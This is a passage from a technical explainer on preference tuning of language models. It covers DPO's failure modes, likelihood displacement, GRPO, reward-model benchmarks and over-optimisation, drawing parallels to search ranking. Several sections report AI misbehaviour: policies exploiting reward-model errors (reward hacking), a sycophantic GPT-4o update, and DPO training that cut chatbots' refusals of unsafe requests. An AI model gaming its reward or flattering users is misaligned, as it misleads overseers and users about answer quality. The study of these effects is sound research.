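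DPO's loss, in contrast, keeps falling as $\delta$ rises. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO has a different goal whenever $\delta^*$ is negative. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' formula above, which applies to both methods, but the result depends on the labels. If the data record that 60% of raters chose one response and 40% the other, DPO's loss is lowest exactly at the RLHF solution. With a single label per pair, the loss on that pair has no minimum, so early stopping and the model's limits determine how far $\delta$ moves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebra behind DPO holds whichever response the reference policy favours. The problem therefore comes from having only one label per pair, as most preference datasets do, rather than from DPO's derivation.

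Yang and colleagues found that their condition fails for 45.5% of pairs with Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta=0.1$. The log-odds under the reference policy had a standard deviation of 47, while $\Delta r/\beta$ averaged only 0.20. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that average would mean raters chose the preferred response about 50.5% of the time, so the reward model was probably not using that scale. Even if the scale were corrected and raters chose the preferred response 73% of the time for every pair, the condition would still fail for about 37% of pairs, assuming the log-odds are normally distributed.

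Learning to rank offers a simple way to see what happens to these pairs. When $\beta$ is very large, DPO's loss divided by $\beta$ approaches a hinge loss:

$$\max(0,\;\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\delta)$$

RankSVM's margin is always positive, but DPO's target is the lead the reference policy gave the preferred response, which can be negative. In the example, this hinge loss reaches zero as soon as the odds of the preferred response are better than 1 to 3. The ordinary logistic loss still has a gradient past the target, but it shrinks as the lead grows. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 47 in log-odds, the gradient factor falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.009 when the two responses are equally likely. If the reference policy favours the rejected response by 3 to 1, the factor falls only to 0.47, so weak gradients mainly affect pairs on which the reference policy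 is badly wrong.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

A policy can also fail because it cannot represent the right preferences. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows this with raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a single score per response fits their preferences.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$:

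$$\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\theta},\;e^{-\theta},\;1\right)$$

Here $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally likely. Making the first response more likely always makes the best response, the second, less likely. The table shows where training ends with $\beta=1$, unlimited data and no labelling errors.

| Training | Response worth 2 | Response worth 3 | Response worth 1 | Average reward |
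|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, comparing only 2 with 1 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |
| DPO, comparing only 2 with 3 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 2.42 |

If the data compare only the two worse responses, DPO learns the gap between them correctly but makes the best response much less likely as a side effect. The average reward falls below its starting value. RLHF does better because its updates account for how each change in $\theta$ affects all three responses.

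Gopalan and colleagues describe DPO as a projection that finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the policy can express, where how often each pair appears in the data determines what counts as close. The fit of a ranker with too few parameters also depends on how often each pair appears, but it doesn't matter how the ranker would order documents it never receives. A policy can generate any of its responses, including those whose probabilities training changed by accident.

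AuxDPO, a proposed fix for DPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's score during training to absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express. A penalty keeps these numbers from absorbing what the policy should learn. After training on UltraFeedback with AuxDPO, a Llama 3.1 8B model answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly, compared with 27.1% after DPO and 25.4% before training. When the training data came from MMLU-Pro, the model scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO. These gains are large, but they don't prove that the policy's limits caused DPO's errors. The theory also covers only policies that stay close to the reference policy, and the penalty requires extra gradient calculations.

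### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred responses' average log-probability during successful preference training. This is harmless if the probability moves to equally good responses, but the paper calls it "catastrophic" if the probability moves to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

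They produced it in a simple experiment. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the preferred token's probability fell, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Some tokens that gained |
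|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | Variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The displacement was harmless when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but when they had similar meanings, probability often moved to tokens that meant the opposite.

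This happens because a language model scores each token by taking the dot product of that token's vector $W$ with a vector $h$ that represents the text so far. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, where $y_w$ is the preferred token and $y_l$ the rejected one. Suppose each token's vector has two numbers, one for how affirmative it is and one for how emphatic. Let "Yes" be (1, 0), "No" be (−1, 0) and "Never" be (−2, 1). If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is (1, −1). One step in that direction lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and of "No" by 1, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. The score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", as DPO requires, but the model has become more likely to agree.

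For longer responses, the vectors $h$ at each token matter too. Razin and colleagues add them up to get $H_w$ for the preferred response and $H_l$ for the rejected one, and define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\|H_w\|^2$$

A high score means the model represents the two responses similarly. The researchers sorted UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained on groups of 512. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with the lowest scores. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, did not predict these losses.

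Displacement can make a model less safe. Razin and colleagues tried to train two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two responses per request, and refusals counted as better. Because the models were already fairly safe, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of requests. For those requests, DPO trained the model to prefer one refusal to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma 2B IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Results on new requests were similar. Nothing in the training rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain the drop.

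Another mechanism, the squeezing effect, can add to the damage. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains that an update that lowers one response raises the scores of the others in proportion to their probabilities, so the likeliest response gains most. Suppose the rejected response has a probability of 0.01 and the others have 0.19, 0.50 and 0.30. One large step that lowers only the rejected response's log-probability can free less than 0.01 of probability, but the likeliest response rises from 0.50 to 0.56 because the other two also fall. The effect is stronger when the rejected response is less likely. In DPO on single tokens, the update for the preferred token cancels these side effects. In longer responses, the cancellation is incomplete because the preferred and rejected tokens follow different text.

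This seems to conflict with what Cai's team found, that unlikely wrong answers make better rejected responses. But concentrating probability helps if the likeliest answer is already right. That may often be true of the code and mathematics problems in their experiments, especially when the preferred answers come from a strong teacher. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several other studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Few responses to such problems are correct, so displaced probability can easily move to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often harmless in general chat, since DPO has improved many chatbots.

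### Repairing DPO

One repair adds a likelihood term, which rewards the policy for making the preferred response more likely:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

In the four-response example with $\beta=0.1$, moving from the reference policy to the displaced policy lowers the DPO loss by 0.045 but raises $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ by 0.693. If the second quantity is added to the loss with weight $\lambda$, any $\lambda$ above about 0.065 gives the displaced policy a higher total loss than the reference policy. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a term of this kind largely stopped preferred responses from losing probability and, in the refusal experiment, prevented the drop in refusals.

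However, the term makes the policy partly go back to imitating the preferred responses, even when it could write better ones. It also controls the probability of only one response. A policy that gave the four responses probabilities of 0.11, 0.05, 0.64 and 0.20 would satisfy the term and still write A far more often than before. DPO-Positive uses a narrower version, a penalty that applies only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference policy. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that DPO-Positive still has weaknesses similar to DPO's.

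Filtering removes the pairs most likely to cause displacement. Razin and colleagues kept the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length, and refusals rose more than with the likelihood term. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusals fell again when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive if people labeled it. Sampling until a prompt has one refusal and one harmful answer is cheaper because it avoids such pairs from the start. The discarded pairs can still help train a reward model.

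A third repair changes the margin. Yang and colleagues subtract a margin inside DPO's logistic function:

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

This pushes the policy beyond the lead the reference policy gave. With a large enough $\gamma$, the best policy gives the preferred response a higher probability in every training pair. The formula can't work as written for long texts, because a 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.5 would get a margin of about $10^{60}$ times $\gamma$. Any working version must rescale the margin.

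In tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the margin raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.1% to 26.6%, and the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 28.9% to 32.6%. It helped much more when the researchers deliberately degraded the reference policy by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. When they used a fifth of the data for this fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate was 27.6% with the margin and 17.2% without it. This supports the claim that DPO depends on a good reference policy, although few teams would start from one trained on rejected responses.

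A margin needs tuning, and it can force the policy to reverse preferences that the KL penalty would have left unchanged. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the length-controlled win rate dropped from 32.6% to 26.3% when $\gamma$ fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Deng and colleagues use a margin that is large for wrongly ranked pairs and zero for pairs in which the preferred response already leads by enough. As they strengthened it, ranking accuracy and win rate rose, then fell. At high settings, the preferred responses also became less probable.

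*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), one of many other proposals, replaces the KL penalty with other measures of distance from the reference policy. Small reported gains deserve caution. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants beat the original after correction for multiple tests. A team should first check whether displacement is doing any harm by tracking the log-probability of preferred responses and reading samples of the trained policy's output.

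### Training on what the policy writes

None of these repairs checks whether response A is any good. RLHF does, because the policy writes A in training and the reward model scores it. The method is policy gradient, which raises the probability of sampled responses that score above a baseline $b$ and lowers the rest:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[r(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(x,y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

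In the example, the reference policy writes A 40% of the time, so the reward model soon scores it during training. The drawback is that the policy must keep writing new responses, and it can learn to exploit the reward model's errors.

Ranking researchers also use policy gradients. They sample an order of the documents from a Plackett-Luce model, calculate its DCG, and make high-scoring orders more likely. If the page has room for only one document, the DCG is just that document's gain, and its average over sampled orders is

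$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\mathrm{gain}(x,y)$$

If we treat gains as rewards, this is the first term of the RLHF objective. An ordinary chatbot therefore corresponds to a randomised search engine that shows one result.

NDCG's discount has no counterpart when a chatbot gives one answer, because a response's weight then depends on its probability under the policy rather than its rank. The policy could write the second most likely response 40% of the time or 0.01% of the time. A discount makes sense again only if the product shows several drafts in order.

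Policy gradient is harder to use for text generation than for ranking. Training can credit each document in a ranking separately, whereas a reward model usually gives one score to a response of several hundred tokens. Good responses may also be rare. If a policy writes a good response once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight samples has less than a 1% chance of including one.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning models, scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It samples a group, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation:

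$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If only one of four answers is correct, it gets a score of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If three are correct, they get 0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. This scoring resembles a listwise loss because each answer's score depends on the whole group, but it doesn't use ranking positions. If all the rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from the group.

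*What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) shows that with groups of two, GRPO depends only on pairwise comparisons. The better response gets a score of 1 and the worse gets −1, whether their rewards are 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.51 and 0.49. A response's average score is then its chance of beating another sample from the policy minus its chance of losing. Like DPO, it ignores how much better one response is, but it compares responses that the current policy writes.

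Sampling from the current policy doesn't remove the squeezing effect. *SPS* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning also concentrates probability on the most likely response when it penalises unlikely ones. This can leave the policy's responses with too little variety for training to find better ones.

### Win rate as the target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the win rate against some opponent, such as the reference policy, is the only measure that preference data alone can justify. Their argument rests on two requirements. A measure should rise when raters prefer a response more often, and it should weight prompts, answers and opposing answers by how often they occur. They prove that every such measure has the form

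$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\text{opponent}}\big[h\big(P(y\succ y'\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $h$ is any increasing function. If $h$ leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win rate. If $h$ is the log-odds and raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, it is the average reward minus a constant, so RLHF also fits the definition. Ranking accuracy doesn't, because it gives each stored pair the same weight however rarely the policy writes either response.

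To see the difference in the four-response example, suppose raters always agree and rank the preferred response above B and B above the rejected one. The table gives each policy's win rate against the reference policy, counting a tie as half a win.

| Policy | DPO loss | Win rate if A is the worst response | Win rate if A is the best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.693 | 50% | 50% |
| Displaced | 0.648 | 38% | 67% |
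| Separate-score | 0.648 | 52% | 54% |

The two trained policies have the same loss and ranking accuracy but very different win rates. Zhang and Ranganath show that sampling new pairs from the policy throughout training wouldn't completely solve this, because DPO's loss measures how well the policy predicts preferences, not how often its answers win.

When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO, ranking accuracy and win rate at first rose together. Once the policy had moved far from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test pairs was still improving. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate.

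They also analysed fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, the resulting win rate against it is

$$0.5+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(w(x,y))\big]$$

where $w(x,y)$ is the chance that response $y$ beats another response from the reference policy. If A is the worst response in the example, imitating the winners gives a win rate of 65%. That is well above both DPO results, although those came from a single pair and a small change in the policy. Always writing the preferred response would give 95%, which imitation can't reach but a method that maximises the win rate could, with no KL penalty.

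In experiments, such methods fell well short of their theoretical advantage. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia 2.8B on two datasets, using one model to label the pairs and judge the results. RLHF did much worse than its theoretical solution, and replacing its learned reward model with the judge didn't help, so errors in the reward model were not the main cause. They then tried 72 combinations of the function $h$, the strength of the KL penalty and the way they estimated preferences. No choice was consistently best, and some runs ended with win rates below 40%. How well a run lowered the training loss predicted its win rate much better than any of these choices did.

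These results come from experiments on a small model trained with PPO, which didn't include GRPO. They suggest that a team using reinforcement learning should work on optimisation, for instance by running several random seeds, before refining the objective. DPO and plain fine-tuning are easier to optimise, which may explain why they often perform competitively despite weaker guarantees.

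## Testing whether a better ranker produces a better model

Training loss is a poor guide to the quality of a tuned model's answers, so developers need other tests. Search teams had the same problem with their offline tests. A new ranker could score higher on them without serving users better, because the tests lacked judgements for many results and graders wanted different things than users did.

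Reward model benchmarks have similar weaknesses. Accuracy on a good benchmark is a fairly good predictor of how well a reward model picks the best of several finished responses, but a less reliable predictor of how good a policy will become when trained on the reward model's scores. Training also depends on how far apart those scores are, and on how the reward model scores responses unlike any in the benchmark.

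### Unjudged results and live tests

Nobody can grade millions of documents for every query, so graders for an offline search test usually judge only the documents that an initial group of rankers placed near the top. If a later ranker returns an ungraded document, the test usually counts it as irrelevant.

Suppose graders marked three of an old ranker's top five results as relevant. A new ranker returns two of those three, plus three pages that nobody has graded, two of which are relevant. If the test counts ungraded pages as irrelevant, the new ranker scores 40% and the old one 60%, but the new ranker's true score is 80%. Teams can grade the ungraded pages, leave them out of the score, or report a range from the worst case to the best. Language models make grading cheaper, but Yu and colleagues list false positives as the models' main weakness.

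The gap is much larger with a preference-tuned model. A fixed preference set contains responses that other models wrote, or that the same model wrote before tuning, so nearly everything the tuned model writes is unjudged.

Even complete judgements can mislead. On Baidu's logs, corrections that predicted clicks better did not reliably improve the ranking as graded by experts. Search companies therefore also run live trials, but these can mislead in other ways. For instance, users may search more when results are worse because they have to try again. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o did well in both offline tests and a small live trial.

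Standard benchmarks can also disagree with preferences about which model is better. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 4,000 language models' results on five benchmarks with rankings of the models for helpfulness and honesty. For models with at least 70 billion parameters, the average benchmark score put only 48–57% of pairs in the preferred order. Using RankNet's loss to learn a weight for each benchmark question raised agreement to 62–78% on large models that were not used to learn the weights. The questions therefore contained information about preferences that was lost in a plain average. But the preferences came from reward models, and the method typically needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions.

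### Interleaving and blind arenas

Interleaving compares two rankers by mixing their results on one page. In a common version, the rankers take turns adding their highest result that isn't already on the page, and a coin toss decides which goes first in each round. Users see an ordinary list, and each click counts for the ranker that supplied the result. Both rankers get the better positions equally often, so position bias doesn't favour either.

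Interleaving is more sensitive than showing each ranker to a different group of users, because some searches are much easier than others. Suppose ranker A satisfies 70% of searches and ranker B satisfies 71%. With separate groups, a team needs about 65,000 searches for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the team can compare both rankers on the same searches, and B does better in 6% of them, A does better in 5% and the rest are ties, it needs about 8,600. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel used interleaving to compare their rankers on 257 queries. One ranker won 95 and the other won 60, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time.

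The closest equivalent for chatbots is a blind pairwise arena, where a visitor writes a prompt, reads two models' answers without seeing the models' names, and votes for one. Unlike search users, who click on interleaved results as part of a real task, arena voters know they are judging, and their votes may record only a first impression.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested reward models by comparing the chatbots trained with them. They used each of nine well-known reward models to choose preference pairs from the same 128,000 responses. They then tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on each set of pairs and entered the nine tuned models in Chatbot Arena, where users cast 12,190 votes over six days. The table shows some of the scores, most of which have a margin of error of about 10 points.

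| Reward model | Arena score of the tuned model |
|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 1204 |
| None (the starting model) | 1178 |
| InternLM2 20B | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 1172 |

The best tuned model led the starting model by 38 points, so it would win about 55% of votes between the two. Four of the nine tuned models scored slightly below the starting model, including the one tuned with the largest reward model. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger reward model, or one with a high benchmark score, will improve their chatbot.

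### How well benchmarks predict the tuned model

Accuracy on past Arena votes was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with them. But with only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.77 correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also found this predictor by trying many measures. They chose the models partly for their high RewardBench scores, which leaves little variation for that benchmark to explain.

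In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) simulated human votes to avoid the cost of collecting them. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. They tested best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and PPO. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the share of the possible improvement achieved by best-of-n sampling, and 0.61 with the share achieved by PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

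A year later, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder benchmark, built mostly from unpublished prompts by real users. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one right response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with how well they chose the best of 16 responses on tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions.

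The benchmark was much less useful for PPO, which Malik and colleagues tested with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on their tasks, and a DPO version scored 60.3. Poor reward models produced weak policies, but all the reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies close to the DPO version. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built on a different base model than the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues recommend copying the training recipe of a top reward model rather than using the model itself.

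Later studies also found weak links between accuracy and the results of reinforcement learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 reward models and found that the correlation between accuracy and the policy's improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on individual users' preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their best-of-n results. It reports an NDCG of 0.92 but a rank correlation of only 0.26, so the high NDCG does not show that the ranking is reliable.

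| Test | Reward models | Use of the reward model | Correlation with accuracy or benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best of 16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-n | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 | Policy gradient | Below 0.4 |

A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two language models that explain their verdicts, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. Their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. When each was used to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

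The researchers then checked the explanations behind the correct verdicts. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's explanations missed the real reason, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's. A judge that prefers an answer for its bullet points may still pick the better answer in a stored pair, but a policy trained on its verdicts can learn to add bullet points to anything. This is a plausible cause of the collapse, though two training runs aren't enough to prove it. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and decided which explanations matched them, so the percentages depend on one model's judgment.

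### Accurate scores that barely differ

A search engine uses a ranker's scores only to sort results, so the distances between scores don't affect the order. Those distances strongly affect a policy trained on the scores, because policy gradient moves probability in proportion to how far each response's score is above or below the average.

Suppose a policy is equally likely to write four responses, with true qualities of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. Reward model A puts them in the right order but gives them nearly the same score, while B spreads its scores out and swaps the middle two. If each response has its own adjustable score in the policy, average true quality $\bar q$ initially rises at the rate

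$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\big(q(y)-\bar q\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $q$ is the true quality and bars mark averages.

| Reward model | Scores, from worst response to best | Pairs in the right order | Relative speed of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0.67, 0.33, 1 | 5 of 6 | 27 |

Multiplying A's scores by a constant would solve the problem here. It would not help with a reward model that separates other responses well but gives similar scores to the ones this policy tends to produce.

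Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved a general version. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy. The time that policy gradient needs to raise the average true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\text{average reward variance}\big)^{-1/3}$$

so dividing the variance by 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times as long. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly. A reward model can also have high variance for one policy and low variance for another, so no single ranking of reward models suits every policy.

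They tested this by training Pythia 2.8B with six reward models, treating the scores of the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They put all the scores on a common scale. One of the six was a version of ArmoRM with its scores compressed but their order unchanged. The table shows this version and three of the others.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
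|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mix | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow. Accuracy still matters in longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner with the imperfect reward models and sometimes began to fall.

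*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same problem with GRPO. An 8-billion-parameter judge was very accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same score to all four answers in each group the researchers inspected. The best policy came from training with a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose scores varied more. The researchers inspected only eight groups per judge, but the check takes so little compute that it can be run before any training.

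Some reward model errors even help training. Shang and colleagues show that policy gradient can get stuck on mediocre responses, because how fast a response's score in the policy rises depends on its probability as well as its reward. Suppose a mediocre response has a true reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.30, the best has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward is 0.16. The mediocre response's score rises at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102, and the best one's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.008. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, its score falls slightly and only the best response's score rises. This error would lower the reward model's ordinary accuracy even though it helps training.

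### The top of the list

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. With an imperfect one, the result depends on where the errors are. Suppose a policy has written ten responses with true qualities from 1 to 10. Reward model A ranks the worst response first and the other nine correctly. Reward model B ranks the best response first and the other nine no better than chance. A gets 36 of the 45 pairs right (80%), and B gets 27 (60%). The table shows the average quality of the response each one picks from a random subset of the ten.

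| Responses to choose from | A (80% of pairs right) | B (60% of pairs right) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The more accurate reward model does better when choosing between two responses, but it always picks the worst of ten. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the best of four responses, which is closer to choosing among many responses than a test on pairs is, but it still provides little evidence of how well the model would pick the best of 1,000.

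Real scorers can be much less accurate when comparing high-reward responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested language models that scored responses against a written rubric. Depending on the rubric, the scores matched a stronger judge's preferences on 66–70% of pairs of low-reward responses, but only 40–49% of pairs of high-reward ones. Accuracy on the high-reward pairs improved most when pairs of excellent responses were added to the material used to write the rubric.

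Wen and colleagues found that the most informative test pairs depend on how hard the developer optimises. For PPO, accuracy predicted results best when the preferred response ranked near the top. For best-of-n, which changed the policy less, a preferred response from the middle of the range worked better. They also found that testing with more responses per prompt made accuracy a better predictor, even when the total number of annotations stayed the same.

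### Over-optimisation

Reward model A's results rise and then fall as it chooses from more responses. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true reward.

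They expressed the amount of optimisation as the KL divergence from the original policy. For best-of-n, this has an exact formula if no responses tie. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. For one random response, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, so

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

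The divergence grows slowly, from 0.64 for the best of 4 to 1.84 for 16, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000.

Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly it is lost. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, for example, the true reward peaks at about 150 samples and is a third lower at 60,000, even though the small reward model's score keeps rising. The best-of-n formula, chosen using data up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

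Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the true reward. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n did for the same gain, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. The experiments used GPT-3 models, and the exact curves may not hold for current ones.

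Random error alone doesn't explain the decline. If true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, a higher score always means higher expected quality, though the gain in quality is smaller than the gain in score. Expected quality falls at the highest scores only if these assumptions fail, for example because bad responses have more variable scores than good ones.

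*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) found this pattern in recent reward models. The study generated 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct responses scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect ones often varied more. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ often fell further behind perfect selection, and in some settings its accuracy eventually dropped.

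Suppose half the responses are correct, and scores in each group are normally distributed. Correct responses have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect responses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. A random correct response scores higher than a random incorrect one 67% of the time. But incorrect responses outnumber correct ones by about 3 to 1 among scores above 3, and by about 17 to 1 among scores above 4.

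The safe number of samples also depends on the policy. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the reward model Eurus lost 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on coding problems between its best $n$ and $n=32$ when Llama 3 8B wrote the programs, but 17.8 points when Claude 3 Haiku wrote them. The top-scoring incorrect programs looked polished, so skimming the highest-rated responses may not reveal the problem.

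### Search spam and reward hacking

Search results also get worse when people optimise for a search engine's scores. Publishers have stuffed pages with popular search words and built networks of sites that link to one another to raise their PageRank. Research on competitive search treats this as a repeated game in which publishers edit their pages to rise in the results and the search engine responds.

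In such a game, ranking the most relevant page first isn't always best for users. In the earlier search for "mercury", most users want the planet and the rest want the metal. Suppose two publishers can each cover either subject. If the planet page always ranks first, both will write about the planet, and neither will serve the users who want the metal. If a planet page and a metal page each ranked first half the time, a publisher would lose nothing by covering the metal. The ranking rule affects which pages exist, just as a reward model affects which responses a policy produces.

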